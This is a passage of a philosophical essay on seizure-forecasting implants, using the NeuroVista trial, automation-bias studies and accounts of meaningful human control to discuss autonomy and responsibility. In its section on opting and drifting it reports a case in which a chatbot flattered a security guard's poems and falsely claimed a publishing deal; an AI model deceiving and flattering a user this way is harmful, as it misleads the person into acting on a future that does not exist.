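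In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that people can partly know what a new experience is like from its resemblance to familiar ones, often well enough to estimate reasonably how much they would like it. They also imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. A person who knows this seems to have a good reason to look, even though she has no idea what she will see. If so, people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like.

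Paul replies that someone who looks into the box for this reason is not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. She also thinks that people must put their own value on the experience to choose authentically when a choice matters deeply to their lives. The first point is correct but doesn't show that anything is wrong with the choice. The second seems too demanding if authenticity means acting on one's own values. A woman might want above all to be content in old age and ask older people with similar hopes how their choices turned out. She would be using their testimony to pursue her own aim, just as the driver uses a forecast to pursue hers.

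Another worry is which people to ask. In an example based on Moss's work, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural therefore doesn't know that her own chance is 50 per cent. The driver has the same problem with accuracy figures for adults in general. This problem makes an estimate less certain, but people can allow for uncertainty about which group they belong to, and a rough estimate may be enough when one option is clearly better. McKinnon similarly argues that some trans people can rationally choose to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like, because life without transition is so bad for them.

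These replies work less well when the experience changes what a person wants. Pettigrew proposes that people estimate how their preferences are likely to change, then combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Paul objects that this would have people treat their future selves like strangers whose interests they must balance against their own. The proposal also requires people to compare how strongly two very different selves want things, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do that.

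Such changes also make it hard to judge a forecast by its results. Paul discusses a man, deaf from birth and at home in the Deaf community, who is considering a cochlear implant. Suppose a model predicts that he will be glad of the implant after a year, and 95 per cent of earlier patients with the same forecast were glad. He can check the prediction by having the operation and waiting, but the implant may change what he cares about and so help make the forecast come true. The same model might predict with equal accuracy that he would be glad after a year if he refused. Even if both forecasts were accurate, he would still have to decide which kind of person to become. If a clinic that sells implants showed him only the first forecast, he might think it had settled his decision.

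## What patients and experimental subjects did with forecasts they could not check

A few people have lived with a real device like the imaginary driver's red light. Between 2010 and 2012, 15 adults in Australia took part in the first human trial of an implant that forecast seizures. Cook, O'Brien and colleagues reported the results in *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (2013).

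### The Australian trial

The volunteers had epilepsy that drugs did not control and had between 2 and 12 disabling seizures a month. Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of each patient's brain and ran wires under the skin to a transmitter in the chest. The transmitter sent the recordings to a hand-held unit, which calculated the risk of a seizure and showed it by the colour of its light.

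For the first few months the unit only recorded. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes how NeuroVista, which developed the device, turned these recordings into a personal forecast. Its software could calculate 288 features of the brain signals. For each patient, the engineers picked the 16 that best distinguished the time before a seizure from other times.

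The researchers compared each program with an imaginary predictor that showed a red light for the same share of time, but at random moments. They needed this comparison because a light that was always red would catch every seizure. To pass, a program's red light had to catch more seizures than this predictor and more than 65 per cent of all seizures. One patient's implant came out before it had recorded enough data, and three patients' programs failed the test. The other 11 patients began to receive warnings.

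Because patients saw no warnings until their program had passed, they could not have hidden its false alarms by taking medicine in response.

Medthority (2013) gives results for eight of the 11 patients four months after the lights were turned on, when the red light was catching between 56 and 100 per cent of their seizures. It caught every seizure for two patients, but each of them had only three in that period, according to DiLorenzo and colleagues. A device that caught just 37 per cent of seizures in the long run would still catch three out of three about one time in 20.

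The blue light passed the test set for it in only five patients. In four of them no seizure followed a blue light, and in the fifth the light was right 98 per cent of the time. These impressive figures are partly due to the rarity of seizures. With the driver's invented figures, a light that was always blue would be right on 96 per cent of days.

False alarms were common even when the device missed no seizures. DiLorenzo and colleagues show a 14-day stretch with six red warnings and two seizures, and a 19-day stretch with eight warnings and three seizures. Every seizure came during a warning, but only five of the 14 warnings (36 per cent) preceded one. Warnings came an average of 114 minutes before a seizure, but in the 19-day stretch the three seizures followed their warnings by about 15, 6 and 30 minutes. Six minutes is enough time to get out of a swimming pool, but probably not enough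 for a tablet to work.

The trial also showed that patients' own records can badly mislead them. Before surgery the patients kept seizure diaries, which the researchers later compared with the implant's recordings. One patient had reported about one seizure for every 17 the implant recorded, and another more than 13 times as many as it recorded. Some of the gap may reflect real changes, since the diaries and the recordings covered different months. But one patient who complained of drowsy mornings was having many seizures at night without knowing it. A patient who judged the light by such a diary could easily have concluded that a good device was useless.

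Many patients' programs needed retraining about every four months, so a patient's experience of what a red light meant soon went out of date. The engineers also left out features that varied with the level of epilepsy drugs in the body, because these made the forecasts unstable. A patient who had missed a dose therefore had some reason to treat it as extra evidence, as Lange would allow, rather than assume the forecast already reflected it. She still couldn't be sure, because the missed dose might have affected the features the engineers kept.

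Four months after the warnings began, the patients' anxiety, depression, seizure severity and quality of life had not changed significantly, although Cook said in Medical Xpress' *Implanted device predicts epilepsy seizures in humans* (2013) that knowing when a seizure might happen could dramatically improve patients' quality of life and independence. With so few patients, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. Large benefits to some patients could also have cancelled out harm to others, and the interviews suggest that something like this happened.

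### Where seizure forecasting stands now

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and nothing like its device is in ordinary use. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved three implants for epilepsy, according to *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, and all three treat seizures with electrical stimulation. In the most positive studies, seizures had fallen by a median of 75 per cent after nine years. Some implants store data for doctors, but none can give patients information in real time.

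Recording at home has become much easier. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, published in 2025, followed people with a small electrode placed under the scalp without opening the skull. They recorded for a median of 433 days and nearly 19 hours a day, and the study captured 754 seizures. A record like this could correct an unreliable diary and help researchers test forecasts. It still has gaps, partly because one participant, whose more serious seizures had unexpectedly stopped, lost interest and recorded for only about four hours a day.

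In a 2026 prototype, 13 patients in a Philadelphia hospital exchanged 1,307 messages with a language model connected to brain recordings, over a median of about five days. They received information about their sleep, possible seizures and seizure risk, and could ask questions and report symptoms. Five of the 13 asked, without prompting, whether they could use the system at home.

The team behind the prototype also imagines a finished version. A veteran named Dave drinks a beer, and his implant texts him that his chance of a seizure in the next six hours has risen to 64 per cent. He replies that he has had a beer. The implant texts back a suggestion that he not have another, and that above 80 per cent he might consider a sedative and a taxi. In Gilbert's terms this is an advisory device, and somebody has chosen the 80 per cent threshold for Dave. But he also sees the percentage, so he can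 apply his own threshold, and he can give the device information it lacks, which the Australian patients could not do.

### Six patients

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 Australian patients, five in person and one by email.

| Patient | What the patient said about control |
|---|---|
| 1 | "I felt more in control when I used the device." |
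| 2 | It gave "more confidence to do things" |
| 3 | It "made me feel I had no control" |
| 4 | "I just ignore [the BCI] anyway" |
| 5 | It gave "more confidence in some respects" |
| 6 | "It changed my confidence, it changed my abilities" |

("BCI" stands for brain-computer interface, the general name for such implants.)

Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. Patient 1 used his confidence to take up activities such as cricket. Patient 6 could bake, bathe and shower safely, and said she could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. These are mostly gains in practical autonomy, though relief from worry may also have helped Patient 6 weigh her options, as it helped Kiener and Douglas's imaginary patient Maria.

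Patient 3 had a very different experience. She had coped with seizures since she was sixteen by pretending that they didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red". Before, she had felt strange only during a seizure, but with the device she felt sick and different from other people all the time. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial, and said that she had no control over what she was going to do.

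This sounds like the loss Gilbert predicted, but he expected it to come from overreliance, and nothing in Patient 3's account suggests she relied on the device too much. She seems to have found the warnings unbearable and impossible to use. A light that is nearly always red can't help anyone choose between one afternoon and another, however accurate it is. She could stay at home all the time or go out regardless, and she would have had the same two options without an implant.

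The magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* includes a similar account from another participant, Hannah Galvin. Her warning light flashed constantly, and correctly, because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She hated being told about seizures she could not have confirmed herself, but her dislike of the device does not seem to have come from doubting it. She complained about it during the trial and felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously.

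Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, helps to explain why a correct warning could do this. Postan argues that people build their identities out of the stories they tell about themselves, and that information about their own brains can make such a story easier or harder to live with. Patient 3 told herself that she did not really have epilepsy, and the light contradicted this all day. Her story was false, and knowing the truth may help her govern herself better in the long run, but she also needs some way to use it. The device showed her the same warning hour after hour, with nothing new she could do about it. Richter quotes a related point from Kellmeyer and colleagues, that giving a patient as much knowledge as possible has the disadvantage of requiring her to act to maximise safety.

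There is some indirect evidence that the information mattered more than the hardware. For two years, a study described by the publisher Taylor & Francis followed 12 patients with an approved implant that stimulates the brain to control seizures. These patients received no warnings, and the study found that the implants did not transform their sense of self or personality. They also differed in other ways from the patients who did receive warnings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

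Patient 4, who "just kept on doing my own thing", is harder to judge. On the first view, this patient might look like the most autonomous of the six, since the device didn't take over any decisions. But if the warnings were good and the patient had no reason to doubt them, ignoring them meant discarding useful evidence. Ignoring them could also have been reasonable. Someone who lives with a watchful partner and never drives might lose little by having a seizure, and would then have no more reason to respond to a red light than the mother on her way to her daughter's wedding. The judgment depends on the patient's reason, which the published quotations don't include.

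### The patient who became one with her device

Patient 6 said of her implant, "It was me, it became me," and "with this device I found myself." The patient, Rita Leggett, has since told her story publicly. She had had epilepsy for most of her life, and had once fallen down a flight of stairs during a seizure and broken her jaw. She was at the hairdresser's the first time the light turned red, and she walked the couple of blocks home and got into bed.

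After that she took medicine whenever the light came on. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that she had averaged three seizures a month before the trial and had none during its two years. At the old rate she would have had about 72. Her seizures returned after surgeons removed the implant. This is strong evidence that the device and the medicine together worked, but it doesn't show how many of the red lights were false alarms. Nor can it by itself rule out that frequent doses of the drug alone prevented the seizures, though her program had already done better than chance before she saw any warnings.

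So Leggett had good grounds for her trust, which supports the second view. Defenders of the first view can point to other things she said. She called the device "as dependable as time itself" and said that with it she felt she could do anything and that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that this feeling may have been a distorted view of her own abilities. If so, she had more confidence than the forecasts justified, since they concerned only seizures.

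We can't tell from this whether she had handed her decisions over. We would want to know what she did on a day when the light was blue but she felt that something was wrong, or when it was red but she badly wanted to be somewhere. Going home from the hairdresser's isn't evidence either way, because it was sensible whether or not she thought about it.

When NeuroVista failed, nobody was left to deal with a flat battery or an infection, so Leggett's implant had to come out. She tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. She was the last patient to give hers up. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with her over six years and reports lasting harm from the removal, which it describes as a break in her sense of herself as an agent. Years later she said she still felt she had lost a part of herself.

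Her grief does not prove that she had depended on the device too much. Someone who loses a good wheelchair may also grieve for it and for the life it allowed, even if they always decided for themselves where to go. But her story shows that a patient can have excellent grounds for relying on a device and still be dependent on the company that maintains it. She had no effective say over whether to keep the device, and that decision mattered more to her than any she made about how to respond to a red light.

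### What six interviews can show

Six interviews can refute the claim that a forecasting implant always makes patients feel powerless, or that it never does, but they can't show how common each reaction is. Even if the six had been a random sample, four out of six would be compatible with anything from about 22 to 96 per cent of patients feeling more in control. The sample wasn't random, because Gilbert interviewed patients he could trace and who agreed to talk. Leggett spoke to him two years after her implant was removed, so she was describing it from memory, and she missed it. The magazine's stories come from the same small trial, so they add detail but hardly any new cases.

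Other research at least suggests the split is real. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review of 36 interview studies, found that autonomy was a central topic in 20 of them. Many users said their devices gave them more control over their lives, while others felt more dependent on technology and medical support. Some preferred to be dependent and were glad to leave control of the device to professionals.

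The interviewers also asked mostly about experience. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*, which uses interviews from the same trial, gives examples of the questions, such as what it was like to live with or without the device. The answers describe how patients felt, but a patient who feels powerless may still be making her own decisions well.

Psychologists call the feeling of control the *sense of agency*, and *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) reviews how they have tried to measure it more precisely. One method is to ask people to rate how much control they felt. A less direct method uses *intentional binding*. People who press a button and then hear a tone tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter than the gap between events they did not cause, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of felt agency. But these estimates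 also depend on other things, such as how predictable the tone is, and the results of the two methods often don't correlate.

Kong mainly objects that these methods concern movements and their effects, and rarely the decision itself. Kong proposes measuring three levels separately: the sense of having made the decision, of controlling the movement, and of causing the outcome. This distinction helps interpret the Australian interviews. When Patient 1 says he could "push on and do what I wanted to do", he seems to be talking about carrying out decisions he had already made. Patient 3's remark that she had no control over what she was going to do is closer to being about the decision itself. In a 2016 experiment by Caspar and colleagues, coercion reduced intentional binding even when people performed the action normally, which is some evidence that outside pressure can also affect such measures.

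But even a perfect measure of the sense of having decided would not show whether someone governs her decision. The woman with decisional vulnerability, who can't tell the device's prediction from her own conviction, might score very highly. To find out whether she governs her decision, researchers have to change the evidence or the stakes and see whether she changes her mind, which they can do in laboratory experiments.

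### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for other information and thinking about it. It leads to *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The driver who sees a blue light and ignores the strange taste in her mouth risks an omission error.

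In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task that required watching several gauges. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, the students who had it followed the recommendation 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong.

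Experts can also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received training in AI diagnosed written cases using a language model's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent, while those whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 85 per cent.

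These results partly support the first view, because they show that people stop using evidence at hand when a machine gives them an answer, and that training and experience don't fully prevent this. But the students could see the gauges and the radiologists could see the scans, so the results support only the weaker argument about a habit of not checking.

### Making advice easier or harder to check

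*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 731 participants, that tested whether the difficulty of checking advice affects how much people rely on it. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. They could check its advice by tracing the path, but this took effort in a large maze. The studies varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation that came with the advice, and the money at stake.

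Earlier studies had often found that explanations did not reduce how often people followed bad advice. In the maze studies, explanations reduced this overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. When the maze was easy, an explanation saved little effort and made little difference. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that overreliance is not simply an unavoidable bias.

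Suppose advice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a mistake costs a participant 50 cents, and a check always reveals the mistake. Checking is then worth up to 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents of effort, and half that if it reveals only half the mistakes. A participant who skips a check that would take 15 cents' worth of effort therefore has a good reason to rely on the machine.

This supports the second view. A participant who checks more when the reward rises is responding to reasons, even if she accepts the machine's answer without thinking when only a cent is at stake. But an average can hide people who never check, whatever the reward, and the first view describes those people.

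*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the same idea to explain a wider set of results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide well with AI advice only if it lets them verify that the advice is correct, so an account of how the system reasoned is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system offers. A person can check a highlighted path through a maze by tracing it, but can't tell from a list of the factors behind a forecast of someone's future behaviour whether the forecast will come true.

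Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. Under the *outcome-graded* standard, reliance is appropriate if people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Under the *strategy-graded* standard, it is appropriate if they accept advice when the system could be expected to do better than they would. The driver who stays at home because of a false alarm fails the first standard but may do very well by the second, which is the fairer test of her autonomy.

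In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 308 participants answered factual questions with help from a language model that replied in ordinary prose. When the model's answers came with explanations, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the answers came with sources people could check, or when the explanations contained contradictions, people relied less on the wrong answers.

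This fits the third view well, because the outcome depended on whether the answer came with something the person could reason about. It also suggests that a conversational implant could make matters worse, since a fluent explanation of why Dave's risk has risen may increase his trust whether the forecast is right or wrong.

Checking can be hard even after the event. The conversational prototype sent 13 hospital patients a total of 58 alerts asking whether they had just had a seizure. They confirmed 9, rejected 22, were unsure about 10 and did not answer the rest. Among the six patients whose answers the researchers could compare with expert markings, the typical patient identified none of the real seizures. When patients confirmed a seizure, they were usually right, but their answers were more useful for reducing false alarms. After the program was retrained on their answers, false alarms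 fell by a median of 73 per cent, though with six patients this could have been chance.

These alerts were about seizures in progress or just past, so the patients were better able to check them than someone given a forecast would be. They still needed the recordings and the experts to know what had happened, but their contributions improved the device.

### From the laboratory to the patient

When more money is at stake, a participant in these experiments can spend longer tracing the maze to check the prediction. The driver has no such way to check this morning's forecast before she leaves, whether a seizure would bruise her or kill her. Higher stakes do give her reason to look for a lift, or to find out more about the device before the next red light.

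The maze studies show that people check less as checking becomes harder, but they don't show what people do with forecasts they can't check at all. If checking were impossible, nobody would check, and everybody would look equally reliant, including those who had thought carefully about whether to rely. The experiment in which people gave up a guaranteed dollar because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice comes closer to testing this, since they couldn't see the prediction before they chose. But they had only a dollar or two to lose and no history with the system.

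Patients have far more to lose than experimental subjects, and many months to learn. This could make them more careful than a student in a flight simulator, or more dependent, since Leggett had reason to fear every seizure that the light might prevent. Patients get slower and worse feedback. A radiologist in an experiment can be shown the right answer within minutes, while an Australian patient might never learn whether a red light had been correct. The patients had also agreed to brain surgery to get these forecasts, so they probably wanted to believe in them more than someone who signed up for an online study.

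A better test would borrow from both. Researchers could give people a forecast that they cannot check before acting, tell them truthfully how often it has been right, and then vary whether the device lacks a relevant fact, such as a missed dose, and how much the person would lose by staying at home. People who had handed over their decisions would do the same thing in every version, while those who had only accepted the forecast would change their plans when staying at home meant missing something important, such as a wedding.

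## Control over the decision and responsibility for the outcome

Suppose the driver sees a blue light, sets off for work, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She may have made the decision to drive entirely for herself, but that does not settle whether she is to blame for the injury. A person who governs herself well can still cause harm through bad luck. But if the driver had stopped thinking about her device, she may be to blame for that reason.

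### Control and knowledge

Philosophers traditionally hold a person responsible only if she meets two conditions. The *control condition* is roughly that the outcome depended on what she freely did. The *knowledge condition* is that she understood, or should have understood, what she was doing. A man who faints and falls on someone's violin fails the first, and a host who serves contaminated wine from a sealed bottle fails the second.

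*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes a strict and a loose version of both the control condition and the knowledge condition. To be culpable for an intentional wrong, a person must have chosen freely and actually known the relevant facts, but to be negligent, she need only have caused the damage and been able to foresee it. The driver meets both versions of the control condition, because she could have stayed at home. She meets neither version of the knowledge condition, because she did not know she was about to have a seizure and had no way to find out.

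She could know the risk, though. In the invented figures for her implant, she has a seizure on 4 of 916 blue days and on 36 of 84 red days. If the risk is the same in each of her sixteen waking hours, the chance of a seizure during a half-hour drive is about 1 in 7,300 on a blue day and 1 in 75 on a red day. If she drives to an ordinary day's work on a red day, she knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives, which is enough to make her reckless even though she doesn't know that she will have a seizure. Other people can expect her to know roughly how reliable the implant's light is and to act sensibly on it, though not to foresee a particular seizure.

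### A doctor who cannot tell the cure from the poison

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A would partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug, because what she ought to do depends on what she is in a position to know.

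Suppose a cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −100. If Jill guesses between B and C, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45, so A is far better.

Jill now has a device that names the cure, but she can't check its answer before she prescribes. If the device is right with probability p, following it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, on average. This is more than 8 only if p is above 108/110, or about 98.2 per cent. If the device is right 95 per cent of the time, following it is worth only 4.5 on average, and about five in every hundred patients would die from treatment for a skin complaint.

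By the earlier method for judging a run of successes, Jill would need 164 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the device is accurate enough. If it made one mistake, she would need about 260 cases. This standard is more cautious than maximising expected value requires. If Jill began by treating every level of accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, her estimate of the device's accuracy after n correct answers and no mistakes would be (n + 1)/(n + 2), which rises above the threshold at the 54th correct answer. The extra caution of the 95 per cent standard seems reasonable, because somebody else will die if she is wrong, and her starting assumption may be too generous.

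Jill is blameless for following the device if she has good evidence that it is accurate enough, she has no reason to think this case is unusual, and her patient understands the risk and agrees to it. If he dies, she has caused his death but is not at fault. If she instead follows a device that has been right only ten times and her patient recovers, she has gambled with his life and been lucky. Many people would blame her more if he had died, but she would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

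The patient's agreement matters partly because the threshold depends on his values. If partial relief is worth only 5 to him, perhaps because the remaining rash would keep him from working, the threshold falls to about 95.5 per cent. Jill can learn how much he values partial relief by asking him, but not from a device that names the cure.

### Blame for adopting the device

Even if Jill can't be faulted for following today's answer, she might be at fault for starting to rely on the device. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

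They apply the same reasoning to a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system because they have no time to examine it. The pilot therefore has to find out before the flight, personally or through others, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have found out and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision. If he reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who did their jobs badly, they may be responsible instead. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

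The driver can make similar checks before she starts to rely on her implant. If she had instead bought a seizure-predicting headband because of an advertisement and never asked how often it was wrong, she might be to blame for a crash on a blue day, even though she couldn't have checked that day's forecast. If her neurologist gave her accurate figures on how often the implant is wrong and she used them sensibly, she is probably not to blame.

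Kellmeyer and colleagues compare a patient who sees a warning light with one whose implant acts without telling him. The second patient bears some responsibility for agreeing to the implant, but he isn't accountable for any particular seizure. They also discuss implanted defibrillators, which give the heart an electric shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13 per cent of patients received unnecessary shocks, which they had no chance to refuse. A patient who sees a warning light has more autonomy than these patients, but she also has less excuse if she ignores it.

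The driver's earlier choice about how to use the light also matters because risk accumulates over many drives. Each half-hour drive on a blue day carries a tiny risk, but if she drives for an hour on every blue day, she can expect a seizure at the wheel about once in eleven years. She could easily miss this if she considered only this morning's drive. She, her neurologist and the licensing authority can decide in advance, with time to think, whether that risk is acceptable. Much of her responsibility for a crash therefore lies in that earlier choice.

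People can be blamed for an earlier decision only to the extent that they could have foreseen the problem and had a real choice. If an employer requires a driver to use a headband, the employer is responsible for choosing it. If the software in a person's implant changed overnight without her knowledge, she can't be at fault for having investigated only the old version.

### Meaningful human control

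The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, and say that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for actions that come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. They extend this view to processes carried out partly by machines, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

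The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant facts and with the relevant moral reasons of human beings. A program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed to track the facts because it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave many right answers but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts, so there is a gap in responsibility.

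Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think being involved is enough to give a person control. They quote a description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", which also fits a driver who puts down her keys whenever she sees a red light.

If we treat the driver and her implant as one system, it tracks the facts if the light changes with her risk. It tracks her reasons if she would act differently when the journey mattered more, for example by going to her dying father even when the light is red. But if she obeys a device that displays "stay home" however important the journey is, her actions no longer depend on her reasons.

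The tracing condition could fail much as it does in the weapons example. The engineers may know that the implant misses one seizure in ten but consider driving the patient's responsibility, while the patient accepts that responsibility but thinks blue means safe. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts both conditions for scientists, treats control as a matter of degree and allows the kind of understanding required to vary by discipline. Similarly, to close the gap in this case, the patient might need to know the implant's error rates and what it doesn't measure, but she doesn't need to understand its algorithm.

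However, meaningful human control does not guarantee that the user is autonomous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant person to be someone other than the user, and that person may have bad aims. When the driver's husband makes the light turn red on Thursdays, the light responds to his reasons and we can trace the false warnings to him, so a human controls the system even though the driver does not.

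### Being able to refuse but not to check

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions under which a human overseer can effectively reduce a system's risks. An overseer who meets the first three is morally responsible, and she is effective if she also has suitable intentions. The conditions require only enough knowledge for the task, so the driver may meet them for one task and not another.

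| Condition | What it requires | Deciding whether to drive | Catching a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would make a real difference | She can stay at home | She can disregard the light |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help | She has it if she knows how reliable the light is | She usually lacks it |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out | She has it until a seizure begins | She has it until a seizure begins |
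| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk while considering other interests | She has them if she wants to protect herself and others | She has them if she wants to find errors |

The driver can therefore be responsible for her decision to drive without being an effective overseer of the forecasts. Sterz and colleagues give a person having a seizure as an example of someone without self-control. Once a seizure begins, the driver is not responsible for how the car moves, and she can be blamed only for her decision to set off.

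Being able to refuse a forecast does little good without some idea of when to refuse it. Suppose Jill's device is right 99 per cent of the time, so that following it is worth 8.9 on average. If she rejects one answer in ten at random and prescribes drug A instead, the average falls to 8.81. If she gives those patients the drug that the device did not choose, it falls to about −1.9. Refusing is useful only when she has a reason to refuse, such as learning that the device was never tested on patients like hers.

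Sterz and colleagues also warn about *pseudo-options*, which seem to give an overseer influence but make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish these from real options that are merely unattractive, such as a driver's freedom to ignore a red light when doing so would be foolish.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, and had seven seconds to choose what it should do. They always saw six actions, of which a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one available. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

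After a crash in the last video, participants who had only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with a single option had made the best decisions in the first nine videos, so restricting their options improved safety but also weakened their sense of responsibility.

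But the researchers had arranged for every action in the last video to cause a crash. Participants with six options felt responsible for a crash that none of those options would have prevented. The appearance of choice can therefore make people feel responsible even when they could not have changed the outcome. Faas and colleagues recognise the danger that designers will offer pseudo-choices to produce this feeling. A manufacturer could likewise add a button marked "I have reviewed this forecast" to a seizure implant. Patients who pressed it might feel more responsible for the forecast without being any better able to judge it.

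### Choice on paper and control in practice

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give a person control over the sunrise. Someone in control must be able to set and change her goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. She also needs enough ways to deal with obstacles, and the parts of her system must not work towards conflicting goals.

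This definition covers both decisional and practical autonomy, since it includes choosing goals as well as reaching them. The driver has handed over part of the sensing to her implant but can still decide and intervene herself. If the implant breaks without her noticing, she loses some control, although nobody else gains any. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to a person and to a level of goals. The driver may therefore lose control over which days she spends at home but still control whether she keeps her job, for instance by arranging to work from home.

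In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) worries about people who appear to make an important choice while their ability to choose is being weakened. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent, but nobody came. He had prepared for the meeting willingly, but the future he thought he was choosing did not exist.

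Ji admits that this case is extreme. The more common danger is that a probability or a recommendation makes an uncertain future look settled, so people stop asking whether they want it. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, knowingly taking a major and often irreversible step, and *drifting*, entering a new life through many small steps without noticing where they lead.

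A single red day is too minor to count as opting, but it could be part of a drift. Over two years, the driver might turn down enough invitations to lose most of her friends, without ever deciding to live a more solitary life. She could have good reasons for every refusal and still regret the result. Being unable to check the forecasts does not by itself put her in this position, because she can still review her own life, perhaps by asking once a year what she has missed because of the red days.

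### Is anyone responsible when the forecast is wrong?

Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they can't foresee what a learning machine will do and so lack the control that responsibility requires. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he held that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

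*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed *fatalists*, and those who think existing institutions can deal with it *deflationists*. Other philosophers take positions in between. John Danaher describes a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. Goetze argues that people can bear vicarious responsibility for machines they are morally entangled with. Tigard emphasises responsibility for putting things right in future.

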